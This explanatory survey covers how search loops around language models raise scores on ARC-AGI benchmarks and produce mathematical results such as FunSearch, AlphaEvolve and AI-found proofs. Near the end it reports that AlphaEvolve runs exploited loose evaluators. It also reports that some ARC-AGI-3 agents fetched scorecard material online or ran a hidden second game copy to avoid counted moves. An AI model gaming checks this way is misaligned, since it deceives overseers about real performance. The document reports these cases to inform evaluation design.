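An outer loop can improve a reasoning model's score even though such models already try out ideas and reject some of them before they answer. Late in 2025, the startup Poetiq released a refinement loop for reasoning models, a scaffold that repeatedly proposes an answer, gets feedback and revises. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the component model, it raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31, in a run that Chollet and colleagues verified. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own mode for much longer reasoning,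 scored lower at more than twice the cost (45% at $77.16 per task, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence*, 2025).

A score of 54% was also close to the average person's. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, estimates from the benchmark's human testing data that the average participant solved at most 53% of the semi-private tasks.

| System | Component model | Semi-private set | Model alone | With the loop | Cost per task |
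|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43% | $400 (estimate) |
| Berman, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ARC-AGI-1 | 14% | 53.6% | $29 (estimate) |
| Pang, 2025 | Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16% | 26.0% | $4 |
| Berman, 2025 | Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16% | 29.4% | $30 |
| Poetiq, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | $31 |

The costs are only roughly comparable. For Pang's system and Berman's second one, they are the totals on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* divided by the 120 tasks in the set. Pang estimated the two 2024 figures from typical prices per call. The $400 estimate for Greenblatt's system assumes 8,000 calls per task, but according to ARC Prize, his 43% run generated only 2,048 programs per task, so it may have cost much less.

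### Loops that change the weights

The models in all these systems stay fixed, so their guesses limit what the search can find. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, measured this limit and found a way to raise it. On a single try, the five open models they started with solved between 1% and 2.5% of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. The models solved 6% to 20% with 6,000 fresh programs per task, and 14% to 26% with 3,000 fresh programs and 3,000 revisions.

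All five models did better with revisions than with the same number of plain retries. This is much firmer evidence that feedback helps than Berman's 60 tasks provide. But the smallest model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts, and among the larger models, extra size hardly helped.

SOAR gets past this plateau by training the model on its own searches. Correct programs are too rare to provide much training data, so SOAR also uses the failures. Suppose a puzzle requires the solver to rotate a shape, and the model writes a program that recolours it instead. The program is wrong for that puzzle, but it correctly solves a new puzzle made from the same inputs and the program's own outputs. Relabelling failures this way turns any program that runs into a correct training example.

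Pourcel and colleagues ran four rounds of search and training on the 400 public training tasks, then two more on the evaluation tasks, using the demonstrations but not the answers. Individual models then solved 36% to 45.5% of the evaluation tasks, and a vote across all five solved 52%. The evaluation tasks were public, so the models' original training data may have included them. However, the models scored 1% to 2.5% on a first try, which suggests that they hadn't memorised the solutions.

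This kind of learning still needs a search that finds something useful. Guillermo Barbadillo built a similar system for the 2025 contest. *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025) reports that the system beat pure search when both made the same number of predictions, yet it solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The model was presumably too unlikely to write a correct program for those tasks.

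Test-time training usually doesn't use programs. The scaffold creates extra examples from a single puzzle's demonstration pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly trains the model on them. This produces a temporary version of the model for that puzzle alone, which predicts the answer grid directly.

The winning entry in the 2024 contest used test-time training and scored 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1, whereas Chollet and colleagues knew of no system that predicted grids directly with fixed weights and scored above 11%. Direct prediction and program search tend to solve different puzzles, so several teams combined them. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with 24% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.20 per task.

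These systems adapt to each puzzle, but their developers also prepare them heavily for the format. Nvidia's team relied on large amounts of synthetic puzzle data. A team from MIT and Cornell, which scored 47.5% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, improved its system by first training it on 400,000 synthetic ARC-like tasks.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Gu, skips this preparation. Its network of only 76,000 parameters starts from random values and trains on one puzzle for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle. Stating one rule that explains all the demonstrations takes less space than listing every output cell, and the same rule then fills in the missing grid. According to Chollet and colleagues, CompressARC solves 20% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in ARC-AGI-2.

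CompressARC separates fluid from crystallized intelligence unusually cleanly. The network starts with no knowledge from training data, so everything it uses comes either from the puzzle or from its designers, who built some symmetries into its structure. It scored 20%, the same as the winning brute-force search in 2020, though on a different and possibly easier set of tasks. A system can evidently adapt to some extent with almost no learned skill, but the systems that scored much higher all had a great deal of it.

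### Adaptation or familiarity?

Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation think these results confirm a long-held view. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they argue that a language model that only retrieves and blends patterns from its training can't solve really new tasks, however large it is. To solve them, a system has to search or learn at test time. They point out that the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 when answering without extended reasoning.

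On this view, reasoning models succeed because the search now happens inside them. Chollet and colleagues treat a chain of reasoning as a program in ordinary language, which the model extends, checks and repairs. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. In many published reasoning traces, the model proposes a rule, finds that it doesn't fit, and proposes another, much like the cycle in an external scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that went further in interactive games, writing the rules as logical statements in its own shorthand.

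Greenblatt agreed that ARC requires some learning at test time but disputed Chollet's claim, at the time, that language models don't do any. Greenblatt argued that searching a few thousand programs could not produce the solutions by itself. Choosing one program from 8,000 supplies at most about 13 bits of information (2^13 is 8,192), and most working programs for ARC puzzles contain far more. Thousands of random Python programs would also never include a right one, so the model's guesses must already be close to the solution. Greenblatt concluded that the model learns something from the demonstrations as it processes them.

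That conclusion depends on how much the model could do by recognition. Its training data contains a lot of code for flipping, cropping and recolouring grids. If the model only has to identify which familiar operation fits the demonstrations, it is choosing among skills it already had. Greenblatt's inference is more convincing for puzzles whose rules combine operations in an unusual way.

Chollet and colleagues conceded in late 2024 that program search with language models didn't yet decisively beat brute-force search using the same amount of computing. This is another reason to treat the 2024 scores as weak evidence of fluid intelligence. The objection matters much less for ARC-AGI-2, whose makers had screened its evaluation tasks against the 2020 entries.

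The more serious objection to recent scores is that models may already be familiar with ARC-style puzzles. One sign of this is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names without being told them. The foundation describes how a developer could build up such familiarity on a large scale, deliberately or not. A model generates new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, even a task that nobody outside the foundation has seen is likely to resemble one the model has practised, so the model has little left to work out at test time.

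Scores on public tasks deserve even more caution. Confluence Labs, a startup, used language models to write programs that reached 97.9% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, at $11.77 per task. The Decoder, a technology news site, has reported that scores tend to drop on the semi-private set, which suggests that models have memorised some of the public data.

Familiarity with ARC can't fully explain the gains from loops, though. Gemini 3 Pro learned whatever it knew about ARC before it was run with Poetiq's scaffold, so its 31% score without the scaffold already reflects that knowledge. The loop added the other 23 points. Familiarity may still have helped the loop succeed, because practice on similar puzzles may have made an unusual rule likely enough for repeated tries to find it.

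Chollet and colleagues accept this limit. They write that refinement loops still need a model with adequate knowledge of the domain, and that the scaffolds they had seen by the end of 2025 were each specific to one kind of task. Every ARC puzzle also comes with demonstrations that a program can check with almost no computation, which few practical problems do. ARC therefore provides strong evidence that search can solve individual puzzles the model alone can't, but only within a kind of puzzle that both the model and the scaffold were well prepared for.

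GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 95.8% could come from better search inside the model, more practice on similar puzzles, or both. We can no longer tell which from static grid puzzles. The foundation now argues that hidden test tasks should differ in kind from the published ones, so that practising on the public set helps less.

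## Can search produce discoveries, and does it need an automatic check?

Every ARC puzzle has a known answer, and the puzzles are similar enough that models can practise on them. Open research problems avoid part of this difficulty, because a system that beats the best published result can't have copied the answer from its training data. Since 2023, systems that combine a language model with a search loop have repeatedly beaten the best published results, mostly on problems where a program can score each attempt.

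### An ordinary model in a productive loop

The first well-known example was Google DeepMind's FunSearch. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which generalises the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four attributes, such as colour, and each attribute has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for each attribute, their values are all the same or all different. At most 20 cards can be laid out with no set among them.

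The mathematical problem is to find the largest such collection, or cap set, when the cards have n attributes. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6. With eight attributes there are 3^8 = 6,561 cards, too many to try every combination. The largest known cap set had 496 cards.

FunSearch doesn't ask the model for a list of cards. The researchers first wrote a skeleton, a short program that builds a cap set one card at a time. At each step it adds the card with the highest priority, skipping any card that would complete a set. The result is always a valid cap set, though it may be a small one. The model only has to write the function that assigns the priorities. The search starts from a function that gives every card the same priority, and then repeats four steps:

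1. The scaffold picks two priority functions from a database of earlier attempts, favouring short ones with high scores. It puts them in a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one last, and adds the empty heading of version 2.
2. The model writes version 2.
3. An evaluator, which is a verifier that returns a score instead of a yes or no, runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the cards in the cap set.
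4. The scaffold discards functions that crash or run too long, and stores the rest with their scores.

A single population of programs can get stuck on variations of one decent idea, so the database keeps several separate populations, called "islands". Every four hours, the scaffold empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island.

The component model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code but none on this problem. The search took on the order of a million samples, and 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 cards, a new record. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and think it made little use of the information about the problem in its prompt.

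They tested this view on a related task, building a set of 3,003 vectors that shows how to combine small cap sets into large ones. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that the full system succeeded in two of five runs. It never succeeded without the skeleton or the separate islands, or when the model always got the original prompt instead of its own best programs. StarCoder, a weaker open model, never succeeded either, but it found sets large enough to beat the previous record. When random edits replaced the model, the search remained at least 240 vectors short, even after 50 million programs. The loop therefore needed a model that could write plausible code, but the model didn't have to be especially good.

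People contributed more to FunSearch than the skeleton. The researchers also used it to study how fast cap sets grow as the number of attributes rises, and its first program raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. They read that program and noticed an unexpected symmetry in the set it built. They then restricted the search to sets with the same kind of symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The true rate could still be as high as 2.756.

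FunSearch solved a problem that neither its model nor its designers had solved, but it took about a million attempts, and experiments on the related task cost an estimated $800 to $1,400 each. It adapted to something new, but with far more practice than a person would need. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that the method works best with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a program skeleton with one part left to improve. They considered theorem proving out of reach because it was unclear how to give partial credit for an unfinished proof.

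### From one function to whole programs

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, which keeps the same loop but lets the model edit whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines long. The prompts contain much more information, including background on the problem and the results of running earlier programs. Evaluating one program can take hours on many chips, whereas FunSearch had to finish each evaluation within about 20 minutes on one processor. The new system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones, and thousands of samples were enough.

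The best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method reduces this to 49, and AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Some existing methods already used fewer than 49, but they don't work recursively. A recursive method can treat a huge matrix as a 4×4 grid of blocks, and each block as a smaller grid, so the saving compounds at every level.

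AlphaEvolve found the new method by improving a program that searches for such methods. Finding a method with 48 multiplications is equivalent to splitting a certain three-dimensional array of numbers into 48 simple pieces. The researchers supplied a standard starting program, which looks for such splittings by gradually adjusting numbers. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points, then scored it by the smallest number of pieces it reached and how often it reached that number. One successful line of programs took 15 edits, which among other things added random noise and penalised entries far from whole or half numbers.

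On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to state them. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide it to valid solutions.

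Novikov and colleagues tested parts of the system separately on the matrix problem and on the "kissing" problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Results on both problems were clearly worse when the model always started from the same initial program, or when the prompt contained no background. Every version had the same computing budget, so the first result is better evidence than most of the puzzle experiments that revision works better than plain retries, though each setting had only three runs. On the matrix problem, using only the small model also made results worse. FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models, so model quality had begun to matter more.

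Other groups soon reproduced and extended the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added a search of the research literature. DeepMind's own follow-up, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), applied AlphaEvolve to many more problems.

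All these systems look for constructions that a program can score. They can show that 48 multiplications are enough, but not that 47 are too few, because that requires a proof about every possible method. By late 2026, AI could supply proofs of this kind too. In November, OpenAI proved that the work needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows roughly as n^(9/4) and that no method can make it grow more slowly, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). The second part surprised Aaronson more, because he had expected any proof of that kind to be about as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

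### Record-breaking elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Number theorists study the points on it whose coordinates are both fractions. Some curves have infinitely many, and a geometric procedure can generate them all from a few starting points. The rank of a curve is, roughly, the number of independent starting points it needs. Nobody knows whether rank has an upper limit. The mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose only to 29 over the next 18 years.

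In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell, a cryptographer, used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was relatively simple, but that both knew the subject well. By November, other people working with AI had found three curves of rank at least 32. One of those people, Samuel Li, estimates in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the search had covered about 10^19 curves.

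These records are easy to check. The web page *Rank ≥ 32* gives the equation of a curve that Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Li found, and lists 32 points on it. A program can check that each point satisfies the equation and then test whether the points are independent. If they pass, the curve's rank is at least 32, however the curve was found.

People supplied the central idea. Every new record comes from Elkies's 2006 technique of slicing a particular surface to obtain promising curves. Starting in August, Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, added several more surfaces. Computing and AI made it possible to search far more slices. It's unclear how much of Claude's contribution depended on the code around it.

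The Sydney mathematician Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks settling whether rank has a limit would take a "genuine new idea". Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected a new record every week after August, which would have suggested somebody had found a general method, but the pace soon slowed. The curves show how productive search can be within a method people had already invented, but they are much weaker evidence that the system could have invented the method itself.

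### A proof from a research system

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009 as a statement about polynomials. If it held, a quantum computer could not answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

After a quantum computer has looked at its input T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Take the polynomial

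f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. No other bit has an influence above 0.02.

According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a fairly large influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat with the polynomial that remains. After it has read relatively few bits, the polynomial is nearly constant and the computer can predict the quantum computer's answer.

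The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof in November 2026. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its in-house research system ran multiple copies of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. The system later strengthened the result twice.

The proof builds on ideas from several mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the new proof and wrote a shorter exposition of it. People at PSI built the system and led the effort. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson says he doesn't know what role the system played compared with the model. Finding out would require running the same model without PSI's system.

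Aaronson had been surprised that the conjecture was missing from a large set of results that OpenAI released in October, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it. If so, the problem was hard even for another very strong system. But OpenAI uses different models, so its failure doesn't show that PSI succeeded because of its scaffold.

FunSearch's designers had ruled out theorem proving because partial progress was hard to score. Lean only accepts or rejects, but it can check the smaller claims in a long proof one at a time. A model as weak as Codey would probably have got almost all of these claims wrong. A much stronger model can apparently work with less informative feedback.

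### Is an automatic check necessary?

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI could already automate a type of task reliably under two conditions: the model's training data covers the necessary knowledge, and the task provides feedback that a system can verify. Cap sets, matrix multiplication, elliptic curves and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture all meet both conditions. These cases suggest that knowledge and feedback together can be enough to produce new results, although 4 successes in 140 runs is not reliable. They can't show that both conditions are necessary, because none of them lacks either one.

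The condition about knowledge is also hard to test. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how well training data covers a field, so a defender of the claim can always attribute a success to good coverage and a failure to poor coverage.

Chollet and colleagues added that machines adaptable enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still science fiction. That claim became harder to defend in October, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Moshkovitz's first impression that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". If that impression is right, the system did more than recombine familiar methods, although it had a large literature to draw on and Lean to check the result.

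Only some of the 372 results came with Lean certificates, and at release hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* states the usual standard that an AI discovery in mathematics needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies it. A model's proof can be correct without either, but nobody can rely on it until a computer or an expert has checked it. Experts read proofs much more slowly than models write them.

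Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

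AI can evidently make rapid progress on work that no program can grade. But the best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects, so the index doesn't contradict the claim that reliable automation needs verifiable feedback. It isn't a clean test of the claim either, because an agent can check parts of many projects itself, for instance by running its code. The scores also don't show how much any loop contributed, because they come from different models.

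Where no program can score the results, developers can use a learned judge, which is a model that scores them instead. Google's AI Co-Scientist, for example, uses ordinary language for both its scientific hypotheses and the criteria for judging them. Novikov and colleagues preferred to evaluate results with programs because programs largely screen out a model's false claims, which lets the search run for many more steps. AlphaEvolve can also use model judges, but for qualities that are hard to define in code, such as a program's simplicity.

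Using several judges doesn't remove the problem, because they tend to share mistakes, as Iyengar found. These mistakes do more damage in a long search than in a single choice, because each round builds on the candidates the judges preferred in the previous round.

### How search exploits a faulty evaluator

Any evaluator can have errors, and a stronger search is more likely to find them. Suppose one candidate program in 100,000 triggers a bug that gives it a higher score than any legitimate solution. A search that tries 100 programs has a 0.1% chance of hitting the bug, while one that tries a million almost certainly will. In an evolutionary search, the scaffold then shows high-scoring programs to the model as examples to improve on, so later generations fill up with programs that use the same bug.

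*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* documents AlphaEvolve runs that exploited loose evaluators and earned high scores without solving the intended problem. This could happen in geometry if the task is to arrange points so that many of the distances between them are equal, because the evaluator has to allow for tiny rounding errors. A program could then earn an excellent score with a worthless arrangement by placing several points almost on top of one another, so that their distances to any other point differ by less than the evaluator can detect.

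Careful design can close many of these loopholes. In the matrix search, AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number, so an approximate method couldn't pass as an exact one. When AlphaEvolve improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, the rule could only rank machines that the existing scheduler had found suitable, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it. When AlphaEvolve made a piece of code 32% faster, the evaluator compared the new code's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct on all inputs.

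It is much harder to get a wrong proof past Lean, but Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement it is given. A person still has to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians intended.

Learned judges are harder to repair, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a neural network will misjudge a result. For projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, the most dependable check is still human inspection. A person can inspect perhaps a few dozen candidates, whereas FunSearch scored about a million.

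## What happens when the rules must be discovered by acting?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve started with a human-written program that measured success. In ARC-AGI-3, the interactive benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player has to work out what success is. Its 135 games have no instructions or stated goal, so the player can learn the rules only by making moves and watching what changes. At launch, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. Before the end of the year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, though with a more helpful scaffold.

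### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The design rules in *ARC-AGI-3* limit how much prior knowledge can help. Players need basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity, but the games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

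The designers also tested whether the games differed enough from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

One of the public games, ft09, shows what a player has to work out. As Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) explain in *OPINE-World*, clicking certain squares changes their colour to the next in a fixed sequence. Neighbouring clue squares indicate which colour each should be, and the level ends when all of them have the right colour. In later levels, a click can also change nearby squares. A new player knows none of this and has 4,096 cells to click.

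The foundation published 25 of the games and keeps 110 hidden, half in a semi-private set and half in a fully private one. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

To calibrate the difficulty, the foundation had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation therefore describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person doesn't solve them all. The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

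### Scoring by the number of moves

The benchmark's score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an AI takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the score for a completed level as

level score = min(1.15, (human actions / AI actions)²)

The baseline for each level is the median action count among first-time players who completed it (the upper of the two middle counts if the number of players is even). If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it earns (10/20)² = 25%. It earns 1% if it takes 100 actions, and 115%, the maximum, if it takes 5.

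A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, with zero for unfinished levels. Suppose an AI clears only the first three levels of a five-level game, at exactly human efficiency:

game score = (1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 6/15 = 40%

Playing those three levels faster wouldn't help, because a second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games, so 100% requires finishing every level of every game.

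Only moves in the game count as actions, so an AI can reason for hours, write programs and run them without losing points. RHAE therefore comes close to directly measuring the second mark of adaptability, which is needing little experience of a task.

### How the models failed on their own

At launch, the official test used a very thin scaffold. The model had instructions saying that it was playing a game and should win, and each turn it received the new grid and its own previous reply, but it had no tools. On the semi-private games, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%.

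The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models playing, along with their reasoning. Staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had noticed that one key turned the container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

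Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. Crystallized knowledge hindered GPT-5.5 in ls20, a game about key combinations. The model treated it as a version of Breakout and wasted moves testing ideas that made sense only in Breakout.

Even winning a level could mislead a model about the rules. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. On the second level, which required the player to push objects and match shapes, Opus 4.7 kept to the same theory and never recovered.

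The two models went wrong in somewhat different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. This comparison is less certain than the scores because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test. The analysts had to use a separate mode to ask it for more explicit explanations, which may have changed how it played.

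### Testing a theory by running it

In many of these failures, the model had evidence against its theory, or the pieces of a better one, but didn't use them. A scaffold can help by making the agent write its theory as a program and test it against everything that has happened so far. This program, called an executable world model, simulates the task to predict what each action will do.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early agent of this kind. The agent runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can edit files and run programs. The scaffold provides empty templates for a simulator, some checking programs and a fixed series of prompts, but no information about any particular game.

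Suppose a game shows a blue square, some grey walls and a yellow tile. The agent makes a few moves, and the scaffold records every frame. The agent then writes a simulator in which each key press moves the blue square one cell unless a wall stops it. Another part of the program draws the resulting grid, so a verifier can compare it with the real frame cell by cell.

The verifier replays all the recorded moves in the simulator. The first eight predictions match, but on the ninth move the real square passed through a wall. The agent searches the record and finds that the square had crossed the yellow tile three moves earlier. It adds a variable for whether the square has touched the tile, which the grid doesn't show, and now all the predictions match.

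The scaffold then prompts the agent to simplify the program. If the next level has a red tile that works the same way, the agent should replace its two special cases with one rule for tiles of any colour. Many programs can fit a short history, and one with fewer special cases is more likely to be correct for moves the agent hasn't tried.

Next the agent plans inside the simulator. If the square can stand on 200 cells and either has or hasn't touched the tile, the game has 400 possible states, and a search program can explore them all almost instantly. The search looks for a sequence of moves that reaches the goal the agent has inferred. A plan executor then makes those moves in the real game and compares each new frame with the simulator's prediction. It stops at the first mismatch, and the agent goes back to repair the simulator.

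This moves most of the trial and error into the simulator, where moves don't count towards RHAE. But a simulator can match every observation so far and still predict later ones incorrectly. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) give an example in *Tycho*, based on the maze game tu93, which shows the player's remaining moves as a bar of 64 cells. Because the game rounds to whole cells, a drop from 64 to 63 after one move is consistent with any starting budget from 43 to 127 moves. If the bar shows 61 cells after the second move, the budget must be between 43 and 51. Nine simulators, one for each budget, would then match the history, and eight of them would be wrong about when the player runs out of moves.

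Rodionov's agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58% with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 games and 41% with GPT-5.4. Results were very uneven across games, and in dc22 the GPT-5.5 agent made 1,586 moves without finishing the first level. Rodionov suspects that agents sometimes commit too early to a wrong simulator and keep refining it instead of considering alternatives. Opus 4.7 did something similar in ka59. Replaying the history doesn't prevent this mistake as long as the agent can patch the simulator to fit each new observation.

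Some agents in early versions of the scaffold also exploited loopholes. One appears to have recovered the game's real name and downloaded a scorecard or similar material from the web. Another apparently started a second copy of the game to try out moves without having them counted. Rodionov discarded those results, cut off general internet access and blocked second copies.

### Near-perfect scores on the public games

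By the end of July 2026, several systems built on the same idea had scored close to 100% on the public games. The systems differ mainly in when the agent has to write a simulator and how it chooses what to test.

OPINE-World has one agent play while another writes and repairs the simulator. The system also counts the outcomes of each action on each type of object. The games involve no chance, so if clicking red squares changed their colour three times and did nothing three times, the simulator must be missing some distinction between the cases. The system suggests that the playing agent explore such cases. It also keeps ideas in plain English until there is enough evidence to turn them into code. With Opus 4.8, which scores 1.5% alone, the system finished 20 of the 25 games.

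In Tycho, the playing agent decides whether to ask a separate builder to write or repair a simulator, or to play without one. With Anthropic's Opus 5, Tycho completed all 183 public levels in 6,641 moves, 61% fewer than the human baselines combined.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried having the builder repair the simulator automatically after every failed check. With Opus 4.8, this made the simulators much more accurate, but the agent scored 83%, compared with 88% when it asked for repairs itself. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be chance. Still, greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better play, because a simulator can predict every movement correctly while the agent is wrong about the goal.

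Ryan Brown's Retrodict requires a proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent makes real moves based on it, according to ARC Prize's community leaderboard. Rodionov's later system reached 99% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) reports that a variant that did not require a simulator also finished every level at the highest reasoning setting.

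| System | Score on the public games | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 |
| Rodionov's later system | 99.0% | $400 |
| OPINE-World | 78.4% | $1,040 |

The leaderboard costs in the table are a poor guide to which system is cheapest. Lehmann and colleagues estimate that, at ordinary per-token prices, near-perfect runs of Rodionov's system would cost about $13,600 to $15,500, and OPINE-World's run about $12,400 to $15,200. Rodionov used flat-rate ChatGPT subscriptions, which may explain that system's low figure in the table.

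The scores are also weak evidence of adaptability. Developers can study the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, and adjust their scaffolds to suit them. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, to show that a high score need not mean much. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did, so its training data may have included material about them. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games from the agent, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance.

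Most of these scores are self-reported, and many come from a single run of each game, where luck matters a good deal. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested another scaffold and found that GPT-5.5 averaged 41% over single runs but 60% when they kept the best of five runs for each game. According to ARC Prize (2026), one prize-winning entrant also found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict scores on the competition leaderboard.

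### The tools that GPT-6 Astra wrote

PRO-LONG saves every frame, action and outcome in one log, and doesn't tell the agent to build a simulator. The agent can search the log with text commands and Python programs. Some logs grew to more than 320,000 lines, far too long to process at once, but the agent needs only the parts relevant to its current question.

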